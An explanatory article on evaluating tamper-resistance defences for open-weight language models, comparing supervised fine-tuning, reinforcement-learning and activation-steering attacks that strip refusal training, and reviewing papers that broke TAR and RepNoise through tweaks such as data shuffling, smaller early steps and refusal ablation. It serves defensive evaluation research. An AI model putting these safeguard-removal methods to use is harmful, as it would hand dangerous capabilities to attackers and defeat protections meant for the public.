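# Testing alignment defences against reinforcement-learning and activation-steering attacks

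## Alignment defences and the usual test by supervised fine-tuning

An alignment defence is a change to a language model, or to a service that trains models for customers, meant to keep the model refusing harmful requests after someone has tampered with it. Companies already train their chat models to refuse such requests, and this training holds up fairly well against people who can only type prompts. But people who can train the model further can usually undo this training with a short run on examples of harmful answers. Researchers have proposed dozens of defences in response, and have mostly tested them by fine-tuning the defended model on harmful answers and checking whether it still refuses. Attackers can also use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for harmful answers it produces itself, or activation steering, which changes the model's internal state while it runs. A defence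 can pass the usual test and still fail against these attacks, for reasons that depend on how refusal training works and what the defence adds to it.

### How refusal training works and how it comes undone

A language model reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a probability. Its weights are the billions of numbers learned in training, which stay fixed while the model runs. Its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes anew for each input. In the transformer design behind current chat models, layers pass information through the residual stream, a vector for each token to which every layer adds its output. Someone with a copy of the weights can change them permanently or alter the activations temporarily while the model runs.

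Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate given answers. For a prompt $x$ and a target answer $y$ of $T$ tokens, it lowers the cross-entropy loss

$$\ell(\theta; x, y) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $y_{<t}$ for the part of the answer before token $t$. A model that gives each correct token a probability of 0.5 has a loss of about 0.69; at 0.9 the loss is about 0.11. The gradient of the loss, written $\nabla_\theta \ell$, records how the loss changes as each weight changes, and training takes many small steps against it.

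The simplest form of refusal training is SFT on harmful prompts paired with refusals. Developers also use preference methods, which are based on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better and one worse. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best known. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is simpler. Its loss falls as the model favours the better answer over the worse one more strongly than a frozen reference copy does.

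An SFT attack uses the same loss but replaces the refusals with harmful answers. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) cites a case in which fine-tuning on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's own service, for under 20 US cents, broke GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. The case comes from *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), which also found that ordinary, harmless training data can weaken refusals, though less.

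One explanation for why ten examples are enough is that refusal training removes little of what the model knows. The model learned about harmful subjects in pretraining, and refusal training only adds a layer of behaviour on top. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes work in which fine-tuning added a thin "wrapper" around abilities that stayed intact. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, cite studies that located safety mechanisms in a small share of the weights and others that found harmful abilities displaced rather than replaced. On this view, an attacker has little to teach the model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, explicitly conclude that harmful fine-tuning often just removes the refusal.

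Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025) instead argue in *CTRAP* that a capable model learns so readily from new data that it can pick up harmful behaviour again even after a defender has tried to erase it. The two explanations are compatible, but they imply different remedies. A defender should remove the knowledge if that is the problem, but if the problem is the model's capacity to learn, removal won't last and the defender has to address that capacity.

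The problem is most serious in two settings. In a fine-tuning service, the customer uploads examples and the provider trains and hosts the model. The survey *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) assumes that such a customer controls only the data, and may even upload harmful examples by accident. The provider can filter the upload, alter the training method or repair the model afterwards. With an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, run and change, the developer cannot intervene after release. The attacker chooses the data, the loss and the length of training, on private hardware, after seeing exactly what the developer released. The developer applies all the defences below before releasing the model, so their designers can propose them for both settings.

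### Two strategies of defence

A useful attack must make the model answer harmful requests while leaving it capable, because a model that answers everything with toxic gibberish is useless. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) sorts fifteen defences by which of these two outcomes they try to prevent. In the paper's notation, $\mathcal{L}_h$ is the model's loss on harmful prompt–answer pairs and $\mathcal{L}_c$ is its loss on tasks that measure general ability.

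Anchoring defences try to keep $\mathcal{L}_h$ high, or refusals in place, while the attacker trains the model. Self-destruction defences let $\mathcal{L}_h$ fall but are designed to make $\mathcal{L}_c$ rise as it does, leaving the attacker with a broken model. Some methods do a little of both, so the labels describe their main aim.

### TAR: training against a simulated attack

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) presents Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), an anchoring defence. TAR draws on meta-learning, which trains a model for how it will perform after further training.

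They start from a model that already refuses. In each round they run a short SFT attack on it, 64 steps on harmful answers from a public dataset, and obtain attacked weights $\text{attack}(\theta)$. They then measure how well refusal has survived at those attacked weights, and update the *original* weights so that it survives better next time. The objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \lambda_{TR}\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{TR}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{retain}\, \mathcal{L}_{retain}(\theta).$$

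For refusals, the tamper-resistance loss $\mathcal{L}_{TR}$ is the DPO loss on pairs of a refusal and a harmful answer. It is low when the attacked model still favours the refusal over the harmful answer. The second term protects ordinary ability by combining cross-entropy on harmless text with the squared distance between the model's residual-stream activations and those it had before this training, so the model's internal processing of harmless text should change little. The two $\lambda$s weight the two terms.

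Computing the exact gradient would mean backpropagating through every step of the simulated attack, which takes too much computation for a model with billions of weights. Tamirisa and colleagues therefore treat the attack as a fixed displacement, $\text{attack}(\theta) = \theta + \delta$, compute the gradient at $\theta + \delta$ and apply it to $\theta$. They also reuse the intermediate points of one simulated attack as if they were separate, shorter attacks.

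The results for refusal are modest. The team ran five SFT attacks on a dataset that TAR's training had not used, then tried jailbreaks (prompts built to trick a model into answering) from the benchmark HarmBench. The attack success rate, meaning the share of harmful test prompts that got an answer judged harmful, averaged 63.9% for the TAR model and 72.5% for the ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Before any tampering, the rate was 31.4% for the TAR model and 14.7% for the ordinary one. TAR had also lowered the model's score for conversational ability on MT-Bench from 8.1 to 6.3.

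TAR did much better at suppressing knowledge relevant to weapons than at maintaining refusals, where nearly two-thirds of the harmful prompts still got through. After 26 fine-tuning attacks, defended models averaged 35.2% on multiple-choice biosecurity questions. The undefended model scored 70.5%, and guessing gives 25%.

### SEAM: making harmful training backfire

SEAM, the method of Wang and colleagues, is a self-destruction defence. Let $g_a$ be the gradient of the SFT loss on harmful pairs and $g_b$ the gradient of the same loss on harmless ones. SEAM's central term is the cosine similarity between them:

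$$\mathcal{L}_{sd}(\theta) = \frac{g_a \cdot g_b}{\|g_a\|\,\|g_b\|}.$$

This runs from 1, when the gradients point the same way, to −1, when they point in opposite directions, and training pushes it down. A first-order approximation shows what that achieves. If an attacker takes a step of size $\eta$ against the harmful gradient, the loss on harmless tasks becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_b(\theta - \eta g_a) \approx \mathcal{L}_b(\theta) - \eta\, g_a \cdot g_b.$$

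When $g_a \cdot g_b$ is negative, the last term adds to the loss. In that case, each step towards harmful answers also reduces general competence.

The full objective, $\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{ul} + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{up} + \beta \mathcal{L}_{sd}$, has two more terms. The unlearning term $\mathcal{L}_{ul}$ is the negative of the loss on harmful answers. Lowering it moves the model further from those answers, so an attacker needs more steps and damages the model more in the process. Wang and colleagues apply a logarithm to this term, which keeps it from ruining the model before any attack. The utility term $\mathcal{L}_{up}$ is the cross-entropy loss on refusals. Training on $\mathcal{L}_{sd}$ directly would require second derivatives of the loss, so they estimate what they need by comparing gradients at slightly shifted weights.

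Before an attack, SEAM barely lowered Llama-2-7B's average general ability, which was 50.8% against 51.6% for the undefended model. The most aggressive SFT attack in the main comparison reduced the SEAM model's average to below 30%, which is close to guessing on some of the tasks. A version trained without $\mathcal{L}_{sd}$ kept almost all of its general ability under the attacks, which is good evidence that the opposed gradients cause the collapse.

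The team counts a model as compromised if its harmfulness score exceeds 10% while its general ability stays above 30%. No attack in the main series met both criteria, but the defence did less well in a separate experiment than the paper's summary suggests. In that experiment, the team built the defence on seven categories of harm and attacked with the others. The mildest attack left harmfulness at 11.7% and general ability at 49.7%, meeting both criteria, though harmfulness only narrowly. Stronger attacks reduced harmfulness to zero but also lowered general ability.

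### RepNoise, Booster and CTRAP

RepNoise, the method in *Representation Noising*, is an anchoring defence that works on activations. Its training objective preserves performance on harmless text, raises the loss on harmful answers, and pushes the activations for harmful text towards random noise at every layer. This is meant to leave little structure that later harmful training could use.

*Booster* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) is also an anchoring defence. It adds the penalty $h(\theta) - h(\theta - \alpha \nabla h/\|\nabla h\|)$ to ordinary refusal training, where $h$ is the loss on harmful data and $\alpha$ is the step size. The penalty measures how much one simulated training step on harmful data lowers that loss, so a small penalty means that such a step helps an attacker little.

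CTRAP also simulates one step of harmful fine-tuning, but it trains the model to break down after that step and answer ordinary dialogue by repeating a single fixed token such as "error". Harmless fine-tuning is supposed to move the weights in other directions and not trigger this collapse.

### The usual test, step by step

In the Booster experiments, for example, Huang and colleagues first defend the model using 5,000 harmful prompts with refusals and 5,000 with harmful answers from BeaverTails, a public dataset that covers 14 categories of harm. They then apply SFT to the defended model, using a customer's dataset mixed with some harmful prompt-answer pairs. Other studies use only harmful data for the attack.

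They then give the model 1,000 unseen harmful instructions, and a judge, here a moderation model, marks each answer as safe or unsafe. The share of unsafe answers is called the harmful score or the attack success rate. Judges vary between studies. The survey by Huang and colleagues lists moderation models, GPT-4 grading on a five-point scale, and simple searches for set phrases. RepNoise and SEAM average the scores from a trained classifier, so their results are on a similar scale but don't measure the share of unsafe answers.

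The last step is to test the model's ability, which can show either whether an honest customer still gets a working product or whether an attacker gets a competent assistant. Booster measures accuracy on the customer's task, such as telling positive film reviews from negative ones. This addresses the first question but says little about the second, since a model could label reviews correctly and write nonsense otherwise. SEAM uses broader benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, which come closer to measuring what matters to an attacker. Many studies also confirm that the defence did no harm before the attack and that harmless fine-tuning still works. Rosati and colleagues make both into formal conditions for a successful defence, and they define resistance as the number of training steps an attacker needs before harmfulness passes a threshold set by the defender.

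Booster cut the harmful score from 33.7% to 8.3% with 1,000 fine-tuning examples, a tenth of them harmful, and from 75.3% to 50.9% with 2,500 examples in the same proportion. Accuracy on the reviews stayed above 92% throughout.

A defence's score depends heavily on the set-up. In the RepNoise paper's own tests on Llama-2-7B-chat, RepNoise held the harmfulness score to 0.12 after the heaviest attack, compared with 0.73 for the undefended model. In the Booster comparison, which started from a Llama-2-7B without Meta's safety training and used mixed data, RepNoise scored 32.1%, compared with 33.7% for no special defence. Both results may be correct. Even within SFT, a defence's score applies only to the particular attack tested, which is often rather weak.

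### Defences that rehearse their own test

All five methods build harmful SFT, or the loss it minimises, into the defence. The table lists what the designers use in training and the attacks they later test against.

| Defence | Attack signal used in training | Attack used in the refusal test |
|---|---|---|
| TAR | 64 steps of SFT on harmful answers | SFT on harmful answers from a different dataset |
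| SEAM | Gradient of the SFT loss on BeaverTails pairs | SFT on other BeaverTails pairs |
| RepNoise | SFT loss and activations on harmful pairs | SFT on BeaverTails pairs |
| Booster | One step against the SFT loss on BeaverTails pairs | SFT on other BeaverTails pairs, mixed with harmless data |
| CTRAP | One step against the SFT loss on BeaverTails pairs | SFT on other BeaverTails pairs, alone or mixed |

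Researchers are open about relying on supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to test defences, and there is a reasonable case for it. A defender has to train against some attack, and SFT on harmful answers is widely known to be cheap and effective. Researchers also take care over the data. In their survey, Huang and colleagues insist that the harmful examples used in the attack must differ from those used in the defence, since otherwise the test would be meaningless. Rosati and colleagues claim protection only against attacks that draw on the same distribution of data as the defence, and Tamirisa and colleagues list tampering other than SFT as something for future work to try.

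Still, testing a defence on held-out examples doesn't show whether it carries over to a new kind of attack. TAR's development gives some reason to doubt that it would. Early versions broke under a two-stage attack that combined training on harmless text with training on hazardous biology. The attack brought accuracy on the biosecurity questions back to 58.7% in a version of TAR that had not rehearsed such an attack. After the designers added a short form of it to the simulated attacks, accuracy fell to 29.7%, not far above guessing. This shows, as they say, that one can patch a weakness, but it also means that resistance had depended on which attacks were rehearsed. Both the full attack and the short form were still SFT. The finished TAR remained less reliable against fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the model instead of all its weights.

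Reinforcement learning and activation steering differ more from the usual supervised fine-tuning test. An RL attack computes its gradient from rewards on text the model has just written, rather than from fixed harmful answers, and steering needs no gradient. SEAM, for example, trains the model so that the gradient on harmless data opposes the gradient from imitating harmful pairs, but its loss includes no other attack gradient. An attacker who moves the weights in a different direction, or who edits the residual stream and leaves the weights unchanged, may therefore never trigger the defence.

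## Which attackers a test has to represent

A defence has to account for reinforcement learning and steering only if its attackers can use them. A customer of a fine-tuning service cannot edit the model's activations, but someone who has downloaded the weights can. The tester therefore has to choose a threat model first, which describes the attacker's access, goal and budget.

### Access

An attacker with the full weights has the most freedom. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024), by the group behind RepNoise, puts open release and theft of the model in this category, since in both cases the attacker can change the architecture, the training loss and the way the model runs. Besides SFT, RL and steering, attackers can use pruning (deleting some of the weights), merging the model with another, quantization (storing the weights at lower precision) and distillation (training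 a second model on the first one's outputs), all of which Casper, O'Brien and colleagues list in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). Attackers can also combine methods. Kuo and colleagues, for instance, removed a model's refusal direction and then prefilled its answers, writing the first few words for it.

A customer of an RL service supplies prompts and a way of scoring answers instead of example answers, and the provider trains the model on answers the model itself generates. Feng, Wei and colleagues (2026) name three such services in *TokenBuncher*, from OpenAI, Thinking Machines and Amazon, and note that an RL attacker needs harmful requests but no harmful answers. A filter that looks for harmful answers in the upload will therefore find none, although the provider can still screen the prompts, the scoring rule and the finished model.

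Attackers who can control a model's activations usually also have its weights. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) treats attacks on internal states as possible only for open-weight models, because users of closed models cannot reach those states. A company that hosted a model and let customers steer its activations would be an exception, so this kind of access has its own row in the table. "Yes" means the attacker can attempt the attack, though a provider may still block it.

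| Access | SFT attack | RL attack | Activation steering | Direct weight edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SFT service | Yes, with data the provider accepts | No | No | No |
| RL service where the user supplies the reward | Only if the provider also sells SFT | Yes, with prompts and rewards the provider accepts | No | No |
| Activations at run time, without the weights | No | No | Yes | No |

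Refusal ablation removes the activation direction linked to refusal. It belongs in the last two columns because an attacker can do it while the model runs or by editing the weights. All four attackers can also try jailbreak prompts.

### Goal and budget

An attacker who only wants compliance succeeds once the model stops refusing, which may be enough for hate speech. An attacker who wants help with a difficult cyberattack also needs correct answers, and Feng and colleagues argue that real adversaries rarely settle for a model that has lost its reasoning along with its refusals. Whether a defence passes a test can therefore depend on which goal the test assumes. If the test measures only compliance, a self-destruction defence such as SEAM could fail even where it had left the attacker with a useless model, as intended.

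Published work makes very different assumptions about the attacker's budget. The immunization paper assumes plenty of data but too little computing power to train a model from scratch. Feng and colleagues assume enough computing power for fine-tuning but not for full post-training. Their RL attacks on models of 3 to 8 billion parameters took under an hour on two data-centre GPUs. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assume a skilled team with good RL infrastructure and a seven-figure computing budget in US dollars.

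The number of training steps is a common measure of resistance but a poor guide to what an attack costs. Casper and colleagues point out that thousands of fine-tuning steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, so a defence that holds out ten times longer may add little to the attacker's costs. They also think it is unclear whether attackers would have much trouble obtaining the training data.

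The budget should also include the number of attempts, because an attacker with private hardware can try many settings and keep the best result. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing tamper resistance, imitates this by running 40 trials of each attack on each model in its main experiments.

### Resistance as a worst case

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) distinguish average-case safety from worst-case security. The first concerns ordinary users who might weaken a model's refusals by accident, and the second concerns any adversary trying to remove them. A claim of tamper resistance is usually a claim about worst-case security.

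Let $M$ be the defended model and $\mathcal{A}$ the set of attacks that the attacker's access and budget allow. Write $a(M)$ for the model after attack $a$, or with the attack running in the case of steering. $H$ measures harm, such as the attack success rate, and $U$ measures general ability. The greatest harm the attacker can achieve is

$$H^*(\mathcal{A}) = \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} H(a(M)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad U(a(M)) \ge \tau\, U(M),$$

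where $\tau$ is the share of its ability that the model must keep. If $\mathcal{A}$ includes the option of doing nothing, at least one attack always meets the constraint. The defence succeeds against this attacker if $H^*(\mathcal{A})$ stays at or below a threshold $\varphi$ that the tester has fixed in advance.

Hossain and colleagues compute a version of this quantity. They run nine attacks and keep the most harmful result among those that lower the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by no more than 10%. When they drop this limit and maximise harmfulness alone, full fine-tuning cuts the accuracy of one model, Qwen3-8B, from 59% to 18%.

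Now let $\mathcal{S}$ be the SFT attacks in $\mathcal{A}$. Every member of $\mathcal{S}$ also belongs to $\mathcal{A}$, so

$$H^*(\mathcal{S}) \le H^*(\mathcal{A}),$$

provided that the tester uses the same prompts, judge and utility constraint on both sides. Suppose the threshold is 10%. If an SFT attack gets harmful answers to 60% of the prompts, the defence has failed against everyone who can run that attack, and no result from RL or steering can rescue it. If the best SFT attack reaches only 8%, the worst case for someone with the full weights is *at least* 8%. It could be 8% or 90%. A failure is conclusive, as long as the judge scored the answers correctly, but a pass isn't.

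The same reasoning applies to a test that adds RL and steering but leaves out, say, pruning. Each attack the tester adds can raise the measured worst case or leave it unchanged.

Adding weak attacks to a test lowers the average attack success, even though the attacker can still use the strongest one. Qi and colleagues criticise TAR on these grounds, because its main biosecurity result was an average over attacks that mostly applied one fine-tuning method to one dataset with different settings. An average can still be informative alongside the maximum. Hossain and colleagues report both, and use the average to indicate how long an attacker might have to search.

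### When SFT tests understate the threat

The two sides of the inequality can be equal, so the claim that SFT tests understate the threat *in practice* depends on several further premises, and evidence could refute any of them.

One assumption behind testing against reinforcement-learning and activation-steering attacks is that the attacker can use something other than supervised fine-tuning (SFT). This is true by definition for open-weight models, but not for a provider that sells only SFT and keeps its weights secure.

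The premise most open to dispute is that some other attack does more harm to the defended model than the best SFT attack, while preserving as much ability. A well-tuned SFT attack that matched RL and steering across a range of defences would refute this premise, and TamperBench provides some evidence against it. A form of SFT that builds jailbreak techniques into the training examples was the most harmful attack on 14 of the 21 models tested, and averaged 0.84 on StrongREJECT, a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.82 for ordinary full fine-tuning. An attack that perturbed the models' internal representations at run time was comparatively mild on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Kuo and colleagues, who criticise SFT-only testing, also describe fine-tuning as the most expressive class of attack.

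The nine attacks behind that evidence included neither RL nor refusal ablation, and only five of the 21 models had a special defence. Where strong SFT already takes a model close to the top of the scale, another attack can't add much harm, and the real fault of many published tests may be that their SFT was weak. Other attacks matter most for defences that do hold off SFT. SEAM's designers reported no successful attack in their main SFT experiments, yet Kuo and colleagues used refusal ablation to get harmful answers to up to 96% of prompts from a SEAM model. They used a different base model and trained the defence on different data, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but theirs is a good reason to include refusal ablation in a test.

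A further premise is that the model still has the knowledge it refuses to share. Steering adds no knowledge, and RL rewards answers the model can already produce, but SFT can teach new facts. If a defence had erased the dangerous material, SFT might therefore be the harder test. One could show this with a model that complied under steering but got the answers wrong. Current evidence mostly indicates that the knowledge remains. Qi and colleagues largely restored a TAR model's accuracy on biosecurity questions by fine-tuning it on data that contained none of the supposedly erased knowledge, which suggests that much of that knowledge was still in the model.

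Finally, attackers must be able to afford the other methods and willing to use them. Evidence that RL or steering needs much more money or skill than the assumed attacker has would count against this. Steering looks cheap, and Kuo and colleagues expect attackers to try methods without gradient-based training before fine-tuning. People already publish models modified without such training. Wallace and colleagues, for example, cite a DeepSeek variant with its refusals removed by ablation. RL takes more work because the attacker must build or adapt a reward, although commercial services now handle much of the engineering.

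### Attackers that earlier work set aside

Researchers recognised these limits early. The immunization paper states that its framework applies only to supervised fine-tuning, and leaves RL and model editing to later defences. In explaining the framework elsewhere, the same researchers also excluded attacks that steer activations. They acknowledged that a defence against harmful fine-tuning would be useless if easy steering attacks still existed, and that a model that resisted steering but not fine-tuning would be no safer. They concluded that developers would probably need several layers of defence.

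The narrower attacker remains common. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (November 2026) defines a realistic attacker as one who controls the fine-tuning settings and has a certain training budget, and it covers both open-weight models and fine-tuning services. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that resistance to fine-tuning is only part of tamper resistance for open weights, and recommends that developers test at the level of prompts, internal representations and weights before release.

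### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

OpenAI took a broader view of the attacker when it tested the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025. The model had ordinary refusal training and filtered pretraining data, but no defence like TAR or SEAM. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI attacked a near-final version with the company's own RL methods to find out how dangerous the well-funded team described above could make it.

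They first removed its refusals with further RL that rewarded compliance with unsafe prompts. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its performance on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. They then tried to make it better at dangerous work, using RL with a web browser and specialist data for biology, and training on capture-the-flag challenges for cybersecurity. In these challenges, the solver finds a hidden string by breaking into a deliberately vulnerable system.

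Scores in biology rose substantially, partly because the model had stopped refusing. On one set of open-ended questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it declined to answer, while the attacked model beat the human expert baseline. The attacked model still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed model o3 on one internal biology test and lower on the others. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 on average.

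Training for cybersecurity achieved little. The model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and it failed on every simulated network unless the researchers gave it hints. Supervised fine-tuning on successful solutions from another OpenAI model didn't improve the results either.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open models without substantially advancing the frontier. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and found that the attacked model did not reach "High" capability in either field. In biology, "High" means that a model can give novices meaningful help to create known threats. The findings contributed to the decision to release the model. METR (2025), an outside evaluator, reviewed the method and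 made 17 recommendations. OpenAI had limited these to changes its staff could make in 14 business days.

The study is good evidence that RL can undo ordinary refusal training while leaving a model capable. It is weaker evidence on whether RL does this better than SFT, because the researchers tried SFT only on cybersecurity, where the model had no refusals to remove. They didn't test a tamper-resistance defence or report results for activation steering. They also assumed an attacker could remove the refusals and mainly asked what the attacker would gain, which is a different question from the one behind TAR or SEAM.

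The comparison is cautious in one respect, because the other open models didn't get the same malicious training. The study therefore underestimates their worst case and may exaggerate how far gpt-oss was ahead. On the other hand, the researchers acknowledge that larger datasets and better tools might have drawn more capability out of gpt-oss. Even so, in March 2026 Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests done before release.

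### Claims as narrow as the test

Not every tester has to run every attack. Qi and colleagues compare model defences with residential safes. A safe with a TL-15 rating can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating does not cover explosives, but it is useful because buyers know what it covers.

A provider that sells only SFT can make a similar claim. Its customers cannot supply a reward or alter activations, so the greatest harm across SFT attacks is the right measure of what their tampering could do. A steering test would measure an attack those customers can't carry out. If the provider also filters uploads, it may reasonably assume that only a small share of the training data is harmful.

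Defences can look much better under such limits. Hossain and colleagues tuned defences against a weakened attack of at most 64 training steps with 2% harmful data. On Qwen3-8B, Booster cut the harmfulness score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full-strength version, in which the attacker trains a small add-on to the model, the score still reached at least 0.82 with every defence tuned this way. Booster might therefore be useful in a well-filtered service but nearly useless in an open-weight release.

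A narrow claim has to state the access, goal and budget it assumes, and it holds only while those stay the same. If the provider starts to sell RL, or someone steals the weights, more attacks become possible and the old result no longer covers them all. Testers must also search thoroughly for attacks *within* the claim's limits. For example, TAR is weak against fine-tuning that trains a small add-on, a weakness that Qi and colleagues note its designers did not stress in their security claims. An SFT-only provider whose customers can use that method would have to count this weakness as a failure.

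## Making the supervised fine-tuning test strong enough

Before adding reinforcement learning (RL) or steering to a test, the tester should make sure that the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) attack is strong. A weak SFT attack makes the defence look stronger than it is, because it leaves refusals in place that a more careful attacker would have removed. It also makes any attack compared with it look more effective. Suppose a hastily configured SFT attack gets harmful answers to 20% of prompts from a defended model and an RL attack gets 60%, but a well-tuned SFT attack would have reached 70%. The tester could wrongly conclude that the defence stops SFT but not RL, when it stops neither and the gap between the two attacks came from poor SFT settings.

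Defences have often looked stronger in their designers' tests than in anyone else's, as Hossain and colleagues note, citing a review by Casper and colleagues. Designers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside teams who attack the same kinds of defence find that the best hold out for several hundred. Tamirisa and colleagues, who designed TAR, lowered their own claim. In August 2024 they wrote that attackers could not remove the safeguards even after thousands of steps, but they changed this to "hundreds" in the abstract of the version published at the ICLR conference in 2025.

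### Small changes that broke RepNoise and TAR

Qi and colleagues took the released RepNoise and TAR models, repeated the fine-tuning attacks that the defences' designers had used, and changed one detail at a time. For TAR, they used the version meant to suppress knowledge about biological weapons, because its designers had reported only marginal gains for refusals. The TAR results below therefore measure knowledge, but the testing faults they show would affect a refusal test just as much.

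The smallest change was to shuffle the training data. The RepNoise code presented the harmful examples in a fixed order and generated answers by always choosing the most likely next token, so the attack gave the same result every time. Qi and colleagues turned shuffling on and ran each attack five times. The published scores fell within the range of the new ones, so RepNoise's designers had reported them accurately. But at two of the three learning rates (training step sizes), the worst of the five runs left the defended model almost as harmful as an undefended Llama-2-7B-Chat after the same attack.

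TAR failed in the same way. The TAR paper had reported that two of the three attacks failed completely and that the third raised accuracy on biosecurity questions to about 45%, compared with 25% for guessing. When Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, each attack's best run exceeded 60%, close to the model's score before TAR.

Qi and colleagues also replaced the designers' training code with a widely used trainer from Hugging Face. With this trainer, the attack on RepNoise succeeded more consistently, and the defended model became as vulnerable as the undefended one. Part of the difference may come from a mistake in the original code, which computed the loss on the prompt and on padding (filler tokens that bring examples to equal length) as well as on the harmful answer. Some of the attack's training therefore went into predicting filler. They also found that 75.3% of the test set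 appeared in the data used to build the defence and to attack it.

Qi and colleagues made their most instructive change after investigating why some attacks on TAR failed. They plotted the training loss and found that it rose sharply in the first few steps, when the gradients were extremely large. They suspect that these gradients changed the weights so much that the model broke before it could learn anything. If so, the defence depended on the attacker starting training too abruptly. When they made the early steps smaller, a routine precaution, the loss fell smoothly and the attack consistently recovered most of the lost accuracy. This attack was adaptive, because they designed it around a weakness of this particular defence, but it used only ordinary SFT.

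Qi and colleagues raised an early TAR model's score on biosecurity questions by changing how they tested it, without any training. The standard test compares the probabilities the model gives to the four answer letters, and the model scored about 25%. Accuracy rose above 45% when they put the same questions in Llama 3's normal chat format, let the model write a full answer, and had GPT-4o or a person work out which option it had chosen. A later TAR model didn't have this weakness, but it had become oversensitive to harmless questions about biology.

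A model defended with RepNoise also largely regained its ability to answer harmful questions after fine-tuning on just 100 examples that contained no harmful questions or answers. This result counts against a method meant to remove harmful information, and it means that a test using only harmful data can miss an attack that works.

The two defences still have some value. Some attacks on TAR failed in some runs, and Qi and colleagues accept that such methods may make attacks harder. They object that the original tests could not support claims that the defences withstand a determined attacker.

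### How many runs are enough

An MIT thesis, *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Zhang, 2025), also found variation between runs of TAR. It tested full fine-tuning and methods that use less compute by training only a small set of parameters. TAR resisted better than a model without safeguards, but the same attack succeeded from some initialisations and failed from others.

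An attacker can throw away the failed runs and keep the successful one. If each run succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ runs is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

A single run has a 70% chance of missing an attack that works 30% of the time. Five runs reduce that to about 17%. Five failures in a row are still fairly weak evidence, since at 95% confidence they rule out only success rates above about 45%. Ruling out rates above 10% takes 29 consecutive failures.

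Few published tests come close to that many runs, which may cost too much for large models. A tester can still report the number of runs and the worst result, as Qi and colleagues recommend in their checklist.

### Searching for the best attack

Repeating one attack deals with luck but not with badly chosen settings. TamperBench, the framework by Hossain and colleagues, automates the search for better ones. Its experiments covered 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters and nine attacks:

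- full fine-tuning on harmful data, and the same with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights alone;
- full fine-tuning on harmful data translated into French;
- three kinds of jailbreak-tuning, which builds jailbreak techniques into the harmful training examples;
- full fine-tuning and LoRA on harmless text, to imitate customers who weaken refusals by accident;
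- an embedding attack, which leaves the weights alone and optimises artificial input vectors until the model complies.

Each fine-tuning attack had 40 trials, and the software used the results so far to choose the next settings. It varied the learning rate, how the learning rate changed over time, the length of training and the format of the prompts. The limit on lost MMLU-Pro score was 10% of the starting score, so a model that started at 45% had to keep at least 40.5%.

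All 21 models ended with a worst-case harmfulness score above 0.74 on the StrongREJECT scale. Undefended models of 7 to 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. Some of the smallest models scored lower, but they weren't really safer. Averaged over the malicious attacks, the smallest Qwen3 base model scored 0.76 and the largest 0.84, yet they refused about equally often (12% and 10%). The small model scored lower because its answers were vaguer and less convincing. In a shorter search on two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, harmful LoRA fine-tuning produced scores of 0.86 and 0.93.

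Among the five models with special defences, only the TAR model had a noticeably lower worst case, by 0.12. After malicious attacks it still refused 38% of the time, compared with 10% for the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so the defence had some effect. But the TAR model was much less capable even before any attack, scoring about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Some of this loss came from formatting, because the TAR model failed to give the letter of an answer in 22% of its responses. When another language model graded the responses and allowed for this, TAR's score rose only to 0.24.

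TAR's result also shows a gap in the utility constraint. The 10% limit is relative to the defended model's own starting score, so an attacked TAR model qualified as long as it kept about 0.16. Because the constraint limits only the damage done by the attack, a defence could pass by making the model useless to everybody beforehand. Testers therefore need to report the undefended model's ability next to the defended model's.

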